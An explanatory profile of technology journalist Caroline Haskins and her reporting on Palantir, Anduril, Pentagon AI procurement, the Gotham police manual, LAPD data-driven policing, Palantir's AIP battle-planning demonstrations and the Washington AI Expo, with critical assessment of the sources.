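# Caroline Haskins on the defense technology industry and military AI

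## Caroline Haskins and the industry she covers

Caroline Haskins is an American technology journalist who writes about surveillance, labour and the companies that sell software and weapons to the US military. Since 2019 she has reported on Palantir, a US company whose software combines and analyses data that its customers already hold. More recently she has covered military AI and the venture-backed technology firms competing for Pentagon work that a few large arms manufacturers used to share. That industry was still small when she started.

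Haskins studied at New York University, worked at The Outline, and spent about a year as a staff writer at Motherboard, VICE's technology site. In October 2019 she became senior technology reporter at BuzzFeed News. Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows hiring in business journalism, quoted her description of the job as "surveillance, platforms, and all the specific ways capitalism and power affect our lives", which marks her as a sceptic. *Insider hires BuzzFeed's Haskins to cover AI, surveillance tech* (Roush, 2021) reports that at BuzzFeed she broke stories about Palantir, Amazon's doorbell-camera business Ring and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. She started at Insider, now Business Insider, in August 2021 and left to freelance in December 2023, according to *Haskins departing Business Insider to freelance* (Roush, 2023).

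Her freelance period lasted a little over a year. Her articles appeared in WIRED, the Guardian and Rolling Stone, and she became a Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, with government surveillance among her subjects (Omidyar Network profile page, *Caroline Haskins*). WIRED then hired her as a business reporter, starting on 10 March 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Wired hires Haskins as a business reporter*). That June, WNYC's guest page, *Caroline Haskins*, described her beat as Silicon Valley, surveillance and labour. In September 2025 the podcast Tech Won't Save Us introduced her as a staff writer at WIRED (*Palantir is Thriving Under Trump w/ Caroline Haskins*, 2025). She probably still holds that post in December 2026, but no later dated source confirms it.

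Haskins's openly accessible work on the defence industry is mostly about Palantir. She published a user manual for Gotham, the company's product for police, intelligence and military users. She has also reported from the AI Expo, a Washington trade show that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's think tank has run since 2024. She does not appear to have written an article centred on Anduril, the industry's other leading young company. But the Pentagon now buys from both companies in much the same way, and sometimes for the same vehicle, so they need to be explained together.

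### What Palantir and Anduril sell

Palantir began in 2003 with an idea from Peter Thiel. PayPal, the payments company he had co-founded, had software for catching fraud, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he wondered whether similar software could find terrorists. He recruited a law-school classmate, Alex Karp, who is now chief executive. In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies, invested about $2 million early on, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

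Palantir's products come in layers. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, describes them using declassified government documents and Palantir's own disclosures. The bottom layer, Foundry, joins the separate databases that a customer collects, buys or can otherwise access into one coherent store. Gotham sits on top of it. Soldiers and intelligence analysts use Gotham to search and visualize the data, identify targets, and work out which forces and weapons to send and in what order. A newer product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects language models to the customer's data. Palantir has also used this method outside the military, building the Department of Homeland Security a case-management system that combines immigration records, employment data, location information and hundreds of other data points on people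 whom officers may detain or deport.

Anduril makes hardware as well. Palmer Luckey, known for his work in virtual reality, founded it in 2017 with Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf and others. According to Arena magazine's interview *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, they meant to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf, without waiting on the Pentagon's contract system. One of the first products was a surveillance tower for the Mexican border. It uses ordinary commercial cameras and sensors, with computer-vision software that detects and tracks people or objects of interest. A software platform called Lattice gathers the data from all the towers and alerts Border Patrol agents, who no longer have to scan the footage themselves. More than 300 of these towers now stand along the border, at a cost of around $861 million by Toh and Ayoub's count. Anduril then extended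 Lattice to drones, which use it to communicate with one another and with their operators, track targets for strikes, and take evasive action.

Palantir and Anduril both work on TITAN, an Army programme to build a truck-mounted ground station. The station takes in data from drones, aircraft, satellites and ground sensors and uses it to recommend targets for long-range weapons. Palantir beat the arms manufacturer RTX in 2024 to build the prototypes. When the Army ordered eight production models in September 2026, Palantir and its partners received $127 million and Anduril $65 million, as Lawrence reported in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). Anduril's share pays for the rugged vehicle-mounted systems, with their power, cooling and controls.

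Palantir makes software and Anduril makes hardware, but that division is less clear in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's attempt to put its sensors, weapons and programs on one network. According to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026), the Army picked Anduril over Lockheed Martin in June 2026 to lead the network's common data layer, which is software and close to Palantir's own business. In a desert exercise in July, Palantir's TITAN stations sent target data over Anduril's Lattice.

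Neither Palantir nor Anduril is large for a defence contractor. Toh and Ayoub, working from procurement data, put defence revenue for the 2025 fiscal year at $903 million for Palantir and $912 million for Anduril. Lockheed Martin took $76 billion, more than eighty times as much as either. But in a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defence revenue rose by 54 per cent and Anduril's by 143 per cent, the fastest rate among the hundred biggest contractors. The true totals may be higher, since Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions can classify what they spend on AI.

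Palantir also has a great deal of other business. It earned nearly $2 billion from the whole US government in 2025 (Yildirim, *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash*, 2026). Its total revenue reached $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 96 per cent on the year (Gerut, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, 2026). That quarter, its sales to American companies exceeded its sales to the American government for the first time (Dina, *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, 2026). Anduril has aimed at security customers from the start and has no comparable civilian business.

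### From Project Maven to the ten-year contract

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop computer vision (software that recognises what is in a picture) for the vast quantities of footage from drones and satellites. Its official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Google and Palantir were among the companies in the pilot. An early use was monitoring the Islamic State group.

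In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. The project continued with Palantir, Anduril, Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Anthropic. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on the use of its AI for weapons. US forces have used Maven's output to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, according to Toh and Ayoub. The project is now a "programme of record", meaning it has dedicated long-term funding in the defence budget. It also led to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gives commanders one point of access to the military's many data sources and is used in targeting. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on the system to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the sum it first budgeted in 2024.

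Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Start-ups that rely on this money cannot easily wait years for a government contract. "Other transaction" agreements helped with this problem because they are exempt from the standard contracting rules, including the act that requires competition. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s. The Pentagon used them mainly for research and prototypes until Congress, in the defence act for 2016, let officials move a successful prototype straight into production without a new competition. The Pentagon made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. A 2025 directive from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made them a preferred way of buying software.

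On 31 July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement, which lets defence agencies buy up to $10 billion of the company's products over a period of up to ten years. On 13 March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) replaced more than 120 Anduril procurement actions with a single contract worth up to $20 billion. That contract runs for five years, with an option for five more.

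The Army described both figures as maximums and did not commit to spending any of the money. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters, according to DroneXL (2026). Mathews (2026) reports in *A turning point at the Pentagon* that the first order under the Anduril contract was for $87 million, less than half of one per cent of the maximum. Similarly, the NGC2 award that Anduril announced in October 2026 could reach $1.8 billion over five years, but its base period is worth $162.8 million.

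The ceilings still matter because they show which suppliers the Army expects to keep. In *Smarter Acquisition*, an article from the Army's own contracting command, Lynch (2026) compares such contracts to buying in bulk and maintains that vendors will keep competing for the Army's business. They may, but an officer with a pre-priced catalogue from one supplier has an obvious reason to order from it.

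In return, Anduril takes on the risk of cost overruns. Every order under its contract has a fixed price, so the company keeps any savings but must cover any excess. Mathews recalls that Boeing lost more than $7 billion under a fixed-price contract for a tanker aircraft whose design was not ready. Steckman answers that moving the risk from the government to the company is the whole point.

### The argument over speed

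People in the defence technology sector often begin its history with a 1993 dinner at which William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen arms executives to expect deep and lasting cuts. Mergers then reduced more than 75 firms to five. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, dates the split between commercial technology and defence from that evening. He argues that the mergers wrecked the industrial base, that China has made repairing it urgent, and that this requires speed and deregulation. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, made a similar case to a House committee on China, telling it that the industrial base "has failed to keep pace and adapt with the times" (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024). He had illustrated the problem in a 2020 book by describing service members with a dozen chat windows open, copying information by hand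 from one machine to another. Stephens also argues that investment in defence technology deters unnecessary wars.

The critics Toh and Ayoub agree that consolidation slowed innovation and left the military exposed to shortages, but they dispute the remedy. Hegseth has said that the new rules are meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The critics doubt that the two risks can be separated so neatly, since a system bought without proper testing goes to war untested. They can point to failures by technology companies as well as by the old contractors. Microsoft won an Army contract worth up to $22 billion in 2018 for augmented-reality headsets and never produced an effective prototype; Anduril now has the job. Drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine broke down, were hard to repair and were vulnerable to fairly basic jamming. At the NGC2 exercise in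 July, which Army leaders called a success, soldiers cooled overheating hardware with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

Some critics focus on the industry's profit motive. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the Pentagon's new preference for speed and scale suits venture investors above all. Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, compares the boom to the California Gold Rush, with taxpayers' money as the gold. These criticisms are fair but limited, because a profit motive doesn't show whether the software works, and Lockheed Martin seeks profits too. It spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025, compared with $4.4 million for Palantir and $1.7 million for Anduril.

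The industry's closeness to its military buyers is a more specific worry. In *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025), the Tech Transparency Project traced a steady exchange of staff between Palantir and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director, is now under secretary of the Army and has promised to stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances. Sankar is a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve and advises on AI, though the Army says he and the other executives it commissioned will have no part in its contracts.

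The critics have the most evidence on oversight. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, contractors must certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep the price down. Congress has raised the threshold for that duty from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025, and has exempted companies that do not usually do business with the military. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon buying under President Obama and encouraged some use of other transactions, calls them a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. He was warning of a risk and did not name such a deal. Nobody is well placed to check whether any exist. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had, what they were worth, or which had gone from prototype to production. In September 2025, Congress's auditors found that its records were still unreliable.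 Congress receives an annual list of the agreements, but the list is not in the public spending database. The poor records weaken the industry's case as much as the critics', because without reliable ones the Pentagon cannot show that faster buying has led to better purchases.

Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, are preparing to investigate Palantir's government contracts, Yildirim reported in November. The company has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, as an adviser on its government business.

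## What documents and product demonstrations show

In July 2019 Haskins published a user manual for Palantir's Gotham software in Vice's *Revealed*. She had obtained it through a public records request. At the time, few people outside Palantir and its customers knew what the software looked like or what an officer could do with it. Its users included the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a "fusion centre" that serves about 300 communities. It pools records from local, state and federal agencies, and from some private bodies, so that police can search them together.

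### From a name to a car and its owner's associates

Gotham stores information as "objects", which can be entities (such as people, vehicles or organisations), events (such as arrests or emergency calls) or documents. Each object has properties, such as a person's address or date of birth, and links to other objects. An officer can follow these links from a man to his car, and from the car to anyone else police have recorded in connection with it.

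An officer can start a search with only a name, but first has to type a reason into the search panel. The name can be incomplete, so "Sam*" finds both Samuel and Samantha. In the example in Palantir's manual, the results are Los Angeles police and county sheriff records linked to crimes, citations and arrests. The same man may appear several times, so the officer has to work out which records are his. Gotham counts how many records share a date of birth or a driving licence number and shows the counts as bars. If the details match, the officer selects the records and clicks "Resolve", which merges them into one.

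From the merged record, the officer can call up linked objects, including vehicles. The officer can then search for a licence plate in photographs from automatic plate readers, the cameras that police keep at busy junctions and toll booths and on patrol cars. The officer enters the plate, an address and a radius, and can add a range of dates. Each result has a picture of the car, a time and a place. A command called "SearchAround" brings up the people whom police reports connect with the vehicle. The officer can open their records too, with whatever phone numbers, relatives and business associates the agency has on file.

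Haskins wrote that all this gives police "nearly omniscient knowledge" of a suspect, which is too strong. Plate readers record a car only where there is a camera, so the officer gets a list of sightings rather than the complete account of someone's driving that she described. She did note that bank accounts and email addresses appear only if the agency has put them into the system. Her glossary also describes Gotham's histogram as a web of connections, but Palantir's own pages show a bar chart. Readers can catch these errors because she published the whole document. The errors don't affect her main finding, that one officer could pull together records from several agencies that would take a long time to gather by hand.

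The manual also shows that Palantir relies on officers to check whether records belong to the same person. The company tells them to read each result and "make sure the record is about your suspect" before going further, and advises that records with the same name, birth date and licence number are "probably" for the same person. A careless merge would attach one person's arrests to another person's record, and the manual cannot show how carefully officers made these checks. The box for the search reason also looks like a weak safeguard, because officers searching for a person can enter that person's name as the reason. Palantir is stricter about plate reader searches, for which it tells officers to enter a case number for auditing.

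### What the manual leaves out

The first eight pages of the manual have no date, and the other 21 carry a 2016 copyright, so much of it was about three years old when Haskins published it. She did not know what had changed since then or what the release left out, and Palantir did not answer her questions. The manual refers officers to page 10 to generate a report on a suspect, but that page, at least, is missing.

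The manual's examples also come from different sources. The search pages use Los Angeles data, and one of the later screenshots seems to come from a fire service. Another shows a database of 1,346,598 people, but that can't be taken as the number of people in the northern Californian centre's files. Haskins opened her article with the raids that US immigration officers were planning for that weekend. Palantir supplied their agency, but a manual written for Californian police is poor evidence of what immigration officers could see or do.

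A manual is much better evidence that a function exists. Officers have to be able to follow it, so the buttons and results must be more or less as Palantir describes them. It also gives a fair idea of what the company expected customers to want. But these 29 pages don't show how often anyone ran a plate search, or whether a search ever led to the right person.

### The Los Angeles police

In September 2020, BuzzFeed News published the materials for the Intermediate and Advanced courses in which the Los Angeles Police Department taught its officers to use Gotham. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers credits the article, *Scars, Tattoos, And License Plates*, to Haskins in its reading list *Predictive Policing*.

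The courses covered more intrusive searches than the manual had. According to Inverse's *Palantir and the LAPD know what your scars and tattoos look like* (2020), officers could search by race, gender, gang membership, scars or tattoos. In one exercise they imported Verizon phone records, and the software identified both numbers on each call, its date and length, and the location of the phone masts. The department did not train officers to assess the names the searches returned.

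Techdirt's *Palantir Presentations Show How The LAPD Is Able To Turn Tons Of...* (2020) also quotes BuzzFeed News's figures on use. Almost 5,000 people had accounts, more than half of the department's officers. In 2016 they ran 60,000 searches in support of more than 10,000 cases. That averages about twelve searches per account over the year, or one a month. Either most account holders rarely used the software, or a fairly small group did most of the searching.

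The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork inside the department, found that use of Palantir was patchy. Some divisions did not use it, and some did not know what it was, as CNN (2017) reported. Others were wary of it. Brayne also described a case where plate-reader data helped officers investigate a series of copper wire thefts. They searched for cars that cameras had photographed near the thefts at the relevant times, got a list of the cars present at all three places, and focused on one of them. This search began with a known crime and a narrow question, unlike compiling a file on everyone a suspect knows.

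Palantir's software played a smaller part in the department's "chronic offender" lists than Inverse's account suggests, because the police set the scoring formula and decided whose history to check. Inverse reported that between 2011 and 2019 officers used Palantir to rank the twelve people in an area most likely to be violent. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives a more detailed account. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after stopping people, and picked out names connected with violence or guns. They checked each person's history in Palantir and other systems and added up points: five for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, and more for violent crimes and guns. The twelve highest scorers went on the list. Palantir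 then produced a bulletin for patrol officers with each person's photograph, address, vehicles and most recent police contacts.

The bulletins carried a warning that the person was not wanted, and that the contents alone were not grounds for a stop or an arrest. The inspector general found that different areas chose people in inconsistent ways, with little central oversight. Most people on the lists had few or no actual contacts with police, often because officers looked for them and could not find them.

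BuzzFeed News drew harsher conclusions from the same audit. It reported that 44 per cent of the 637 people listed had never been arrested for a violent or gun-related crime, and that the inspector general could find no evidence that the wider programme reduced crime. The audit's own summary is more guarded about that effect. Targeted crime had fallen overall as police presence rose, but results for individual areas and quarters were mixed, and the inspector general advised against drawing strong conclusions from the statistics. Unlike training slides, the audit still gives evidence of what police did with the lists and whether it seemed to help.

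### Chatbots and battle plans

Less public information is available about Palantir's military software. In March 2026 WIRED published an article on how the armed forces might be using AI chatbots, drawing on Palantir software demonstrations and Pentagon records. The newsletter Ben's Bites lists the article under Haskins's name. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* (2026) gives a second-hand account that credits WIRED but doesn't name Haskins.

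The demonstrations feature the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which analysts use through a chat window. Its language models have included Anthropic's chatbot Claude since a partnership that Anthropic announced in November 2024. NDTV describes analysts asking the system to interpret satellite images, draw up strategies on a digital map and write short intelligence reports. In a 2025 demonstration, Claude wrote a report about Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields. The attack was already famous, so the report was much easier to check than one from a live battlefield.

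NDTV does not say which details came from the demonstrations and which came from the Pentagon records. The demonstrations are weaker evidence because they mainly show what the company wants to sell, whereas the Pentagon's records can show that an office ordered a feature or turned it on.

NDTV's longest example also closely resembles a video that Palantir released in April 2023 to launch AIP. If it shows the same scenario, part of the evidence in the 2026 article was three years old and predated Claude's availability in Palantir's software. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars...* (2023) and *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describe the video in some detail.

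In the fictional scenario, a military operator responsible for eastern Europe receives an alert from AIP that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks for more details, then asks which units these might be, and the language model makes a guess. The operator then requests a drone to get better pictures, and video from a Reaper confirms that a T-80, a Soviet-era tank, is close to friendly troops.

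The operator now asks AIP for three courses of action, the military term for options put to a commander. The chatbot suggests an F-16 fighter jet, long-range artillery, or a ground team with Javelin anti-tank missiles. AIP sends the list up the chain of command. It can also report whether nearby troops have enough Javelins. The commander picks the ground team, and AIP plots a route to the tank and helps organise the jamming of the enemy's communications.

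People make only a few of the decisions in the video. The operator decides what to ask and whether to believe the answers, and the commander decides whether to attack and how. The software detects the threat, estimates which unit it is, generates the options, checks the supplies and plans the route. Vice objected that the human does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and then approve it, which is a reasonable description. Commanders have always chosen from options that others prepared, but nobody in the video seems to check the work behind the options, which is a newer problem.

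All three options are attacks, and none is to wait or to keep the drone overhead for another hour. That isn't the model's fault, because the operator had asked for ways to "target this enemy equipment". But a commander who receives only the list may never see the operator's request.

Two published accounts of the same video disagree about whether software or a person does the jamming. In Vice's account, AIP automates it. In *Battlefield Chat*, the commander orders an electronic warfare specialist to do it. That would be an important difference in a real operation.

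### What a demonstration cannot test

Palantir wrote the scenario in the video, so the one correct alert about a tank provides no evidence of the system's accuracy. A proper test would count misses and false alarms across hundreds of cases in which the truth is known, including many with no tank. It would also include bad weather, decoys and jammed sensors.

In 2023 the critics worried most about the language models themselves. Those in the video were small open models with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, and *Battlefield Chat* warned that such models invent facts and fail at basic arithmetic. That objection is weaker now because the models of 2026 are far more capable. But a better model still needs to be tested on the specific job and data, and the video contains no test of any model.

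Palantir responded to safety concerns by pointing to its controls. Customers decide what data each model can access and what it can do, and AIP keeps a secure record of what operators did. Both are useful, since an access rule can keep a model away from a classified file and a log can help investigators reconstruct a bad strike. But neither makes a model more likely to be right when it identifies a vehicle in a picture as a tank.

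AIP also lets customers change models, so any one demonstration goes out of date quickly. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on the use of Claude, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the Pentagon had already replaced the model without any operational effect (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If Sankar is right, the demonstrations with Claude no longer show the current system. The sequence of alert, question, options and approval may well be unchanged, because it is part of Palantir's software, not the model.

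The sequence appears to be getting shorter. In May 2026 Palantir representatives described the software behind the Maven Smart System to the defence publisher Janes. They described automation reaching the point where a person approves a target and the system makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, *Special Report*, 2026). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target information and passed it on by phone or tablet. This is again the company's account of its own product, and it is not evidence of how US forces have used Maven in war. It also omits how long the soldier had to look at the target and how much of the evidence for it they could see, which would help most in judging the soldier's role.

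## What she reported from the AI Expo

Eric Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), runs the AI Expo in Washington's convention centre. Palantir's staff demonstrate their software there. Haskins covered the first expo, in May 2024, for the Guardian and the second, in June 2025, for WIRED.

SCSP's *AI Expo for National Competitiveness & Ash Carter Exchange FAQ* (2024) described the first expo as an "educational event", and SCSP does not call it a trade show. For 2025, SCSP's *Exhibitor Application Terms & Conditions* barred companies from selling anything on the floor. This made little difference to defence firms, since the Pentagon does not buy targeting software at exhibition stands. Palantir was the lead sponsor of the first expo, which SCSP (2024) announced that February.

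### The first expo

Haskins wrote her Guardian article in the first person, and its headline included the words "soul-destroying day". Editors usually write headlines, so the phrase may not be hers, but readers saw that judgment before any of the evidence. The first person does make it clear to readers that they are getting a single reporter's day. Other reporters described the same event, some much more warmly, and the details that follow come from them.

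The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024) describes a former submarine officer demonstrating Gaia, Palantir's mapping software, under a large sign that read "To Empower Warfighters". The demonstration showed an alarming scenario in the waters around Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast. Fox News' *Modern warfare being reshaped by AI* is a friendlier account, in which Shannon Clark, a former intelligence analyst who has led research and development for Palantir, takes the crew through four demonstrations. One product, Maverick, lists targets, the order in which to attack them and the means to use on each. Clark said that work that once took days or weeks now took minutes, and that people still made the key decisions.

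Jack Poulson, a severe critic of the industry who writes the newsletter All-Source Intelligence, asked about civilians. Poulson (2024) reports in *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China* that fairly junior Palantir employees gave presentations on "civilian harm mitigation" on both days. But when a visitor asked how software that pairs weapons with targets accounted for civilian harm, the manager demonstrating it took the demonstration off the screen. The manager may not have had permission to answer, but a company that gives presentations on sparing civilians should expect that question when it demonstrates targeting software.

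The main panel brought together Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive; Schmidt; Mark Milley, the retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA. SCSP posted a recording of the panel a month after Poulson's article appeared. Poulson reported that the audience applauded Karp for claiming to be the only head of a listed company to stand up to students protesting against Israel's invasion of Gaza. Karp said the protests mattered because if his side lost that debate, the West would never be able to deploy an army again. Milley warned against self-righteousness about Israel, saying that American forces had killed many innocent people in Mosul and Raqqa and had destroyed 69 Japanese cities besides Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

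The next day Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said the argument about Silicon Valley's work for national defence was finished. Six years earlier, Google employees had pushed the company out of Project Maven.

### Karp's defence of military work

Karp answered the protesters by telling the panel, "If you don't want war, you have to be strong," and calling Palantir's side the real peace activists. He argued that Hamas would never give up while students in the West were marching for it. He applied the same reasoning to China in his interview with Fox News, where he called for weapons "that scare the living F out of our adversaries". He wanted the United States to dominate military AI first and then set rules to contain it, as he said it had done with nuclear weapons. That precedent is less reassuring than he suggested, because the American nuclear monopoly lasted four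 years and the first treaty to restrict testing came only in 1963.

He also called civilian deaths "a tech problem" and argued that better technology should drastically reduce them. Milley disagreed, according to Breaking Defense's *Can tech reduce civilian deaths in conflict?* (2024). Because more and more people live in cities, he expected future wars to happen there, with very high civilian losses whatever the technology. He said the public's most dangerous misconception was that "wonder weapons" could make war painless. Cohen was more hopeful and pointed to precise strikes in Ukraine, though he conceded that most had been in open country. Schmidt expected fewer civilian casualties if the technology was "well executed", but said nobody had a good answer for fighting that moves faster than people can decide.

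Milley's objection deserves extra weight because he supported Palantir. Karp had just told the audience that the general fought to get the company's software into the military, and Milley had agreed.

Karp has since become blunter. At Palantir's own customer conference in March 2026, he said that supporting American soldiers "sometimes means that people on the other side don't go home", and that the company was very proud of its part. heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* also reports his broader claim that every operation that had killed the enemy with few innocent deaths had involved software, and that Palantir was "in every single one of those fights". heise's reporter found no independently verifiable evidence for the success figures that speakers gave at the conference. Even if Karp's claim is true, it doesn't show that the software helped, because he counted only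 the operations that worked. If Palantir is in every fight, it was also in those that went wrong, and he would need to compare the two.

Karp made a more political argument the same month, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, reports his warning that AI companies will be nationalised if they take away white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the military. He thought left and right would agree on that, even if they agreed on nothing else. He may be right about the politics, and that would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show that the work is good. Karp also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because Palantir's platform depends on models that other companies make.

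On the same occasion he called Palantir "the anti-surveillance company". This is hard to accept given the police manual that Haskins published, which includes steps for tracing a suspect's car.

### Shut out of the booth

The second expo ran from 2 to 4 June 2025. On the first day, pro-Palestinian protesters interrupted a panel with the Navy secretary, John Phelan, and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who runs Palantir's defence business. An announcer apologised to Phelan and said it was wonderful "to live in a country where people are allowed to speak their mind", according to Mediaite's *Pro-Palestine Demonstrators Storm Stage at Event With Navy Secretary* (2025).

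Haskins was at Palantir's booth the next day. She described what happened in her WIRED article, and Techdirt's *Palantir Continues To Burnish Its Evil Tech Overlord Reputation* quotes the passage. She was taking notes, photographs and videos while other companies demonstrated software. They were partners in FedStart, a Palantir program that lets firms use its cloud systems to get certified for government work. When she returned after briefly stepping away, Eliano Younes, Palantir's head of strategic engagement, told her WIRED was not allowed there. She asked why, and he repeated himself and said he would call the police if WIRED tried to return.

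She wrote that Palantir had kicked her out, though more precisely it kept her from coming back in. This time she wrote in the third person, calling herself "the WIRED journalist, who is also the author of this article". The phrase is clumsy but honest, since readers need to know that the reporter was also a party to the dispute.

Palantir then had other journalists removed. Poulson, who was one of them, gives the fullest account in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*. Jessica Le Masurier, a correspondent for the television channel France 24, had tried to ask a question at a talk by Younes and was refused. She then pressed Palantir's staff on camera about a $30 million change to its contract with the immigration agency ICE for a system called ImmigrationOS, and Palantir had her removed. Poulson and Max Blumenthal, who runs the website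 The Grayzone, filmed this, and three Palantir employees, including Younes, got security guards to remove both men from the main hall.

The two men negotiated their way back in by promising to film only with permission. About an hour later, Blumenthal was permanently ejected after he asked Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, about his role in loosening limits on the killing of Palestinian civilians. Poulson does not attribute that ejection to Palantir.

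Poulson's version is detailed, but he was angry, involved and opposed to the whole event. Haskins's article is not independent confirmation of it, because in the passage quoted by Roush (2025), in *Palantir removes journalists watching demonstration*, she cites Poulson for the removals and for the reporters' return. She also describes Le Masurier as attending independently, not for France 24. The part she witnessed directly is her own encounter with Younes.

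SCSP's justification, Poulson writes, was that filming without explicit permission broke the rules of attendance. A year earlier, it had told visitors the opposite, writing in its answers for the 2024 expo, "Yes, photography and videography is allowed!" and encouraging them to post the results. The 2025 contract with exhibitors doesn't ban visitors from filming either. It lets SCSP film every booth, add rules with reasonable notice, and remove people whose conduct it judges out of keeping with the event. SCSP therefore had wide powers over the hall, but visitors can't follow a filming rule before they know about it, and these visitors learned of it from a security guard. Techdirt reports milder terms for the journalists' return, requiring only that they stop filming any attendee who asked them to.

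Younes defended himself afterwards in a long post on X. According to Techdirt, he complained about unflattering coverage and about a reporter who had once been rude at a press conference. Techdirt plainly loathes Palantir, so his reasons may have been better than its summary suggests. Haskins noted that the removals came just after Palantir began attacking a New York Times article of 30 May about its work compiling data on Americans. Palantir called the article "blatantly untrue" and said it never collected data to surveil Americans unlawfully, though the Times had not alleged that it did. The timing makes a connection plausible, but Younes gave her no reason at the booth.

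Palantir could reasonably refuse to talk to a reporter or admit one to its booth. Threatening to call the police on someone who had been watching a public demonstration was much harsher, and having guards remove journalists from a hall it shared with hundreds of other people is even harder to defend. SCSP, which describes the expo as "for everyone", held it for a third time in May 2026.

### The same hall in other reports

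The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department*, another hostile report on the 2025 expo, is about money. Its strongest evidence comes from Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, who apologised from the stage for having been a bad customer and asked the companies to "become rich off selling to the United States Army". General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, wanted their help in making the case for more flexible funding.

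On the expo floor, Palantir had built a huge metal-plated meeting room to advertise its shipbuilding software, and was also showing an Anthropic model that answered questions about the positions of ships in the South China Sea. The lead sponsor that year was Rhombus Power, which sells software for predicting events such as invasions. Its chief executive has claimed that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions it made in 2023 were accurate. That is 78 per cent, but the figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Christopher Miller, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, held up a copy of *Ender's Game* and told the company that this was what he needed. In the novel, adults trick gifted children into fighting a real war by remote control.

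The New Republic concludes that "remote-controlled mass murder" was the product on sale, but much of its evidence is more ordinary, including shipbuilding software and a tool for coping with tariffs. Driscoll's remark is stronger than that conclusion because it directly shows a senior official inviting companies to profit. The New Republic is more useful for understanding why the industry is growing, while Haskins's WIRED report is more useful for judging how Palantir responds to scrutiny, because it shows how the company treated an unwelcome reporter.

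Domen (2025) describes the expo quite differently in *Robots roam the floor among racing drones at this AI expo*, a local report for the Washington radio station WTOP. Domen quotes an interviewee on the mission to "educate the public about what's out there" and reminds readers that registration is free. The expo had robots, racing drones and targeting software, and a reporter could fill an article with any of them.

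### What a reporter can learn there

Reporters who attend see small details that no official recording would include and that are hard to get from a company's press office. Poulson saw a demonstration disappear from a screen, and a guard confirmed that he was searching Poulson's bag for flags.

The speakers also have a friendly audience, and some speak more frankly because of it. But SCSP had said in advance that it would record the 2024 stage sessions for YouTube, and the people at the booths were representing their employers. The 2025 contract barred exhibitors from disparaging the event's sponsor, in private or in public. An engineer with doubts about targeting software had little reason to voice them at the company's booth.

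The expo is also a poor sample of the industry. Exhibitors in 2025 paid $40 or $50 a square foot, so the hall favoured companies that wanted to be seen there and could afford a large space. Palantir is unusually prominent in reports from both years, and Karp is unusually combative. The three other speakers on his own panel ranged from cautious support for his view of technology to outright disagreement. A reporter who asked every exhibitor that sells targeting technology the same question about civilian harm, and counted how many refused to answer, would have much better grounds for describing the industry.

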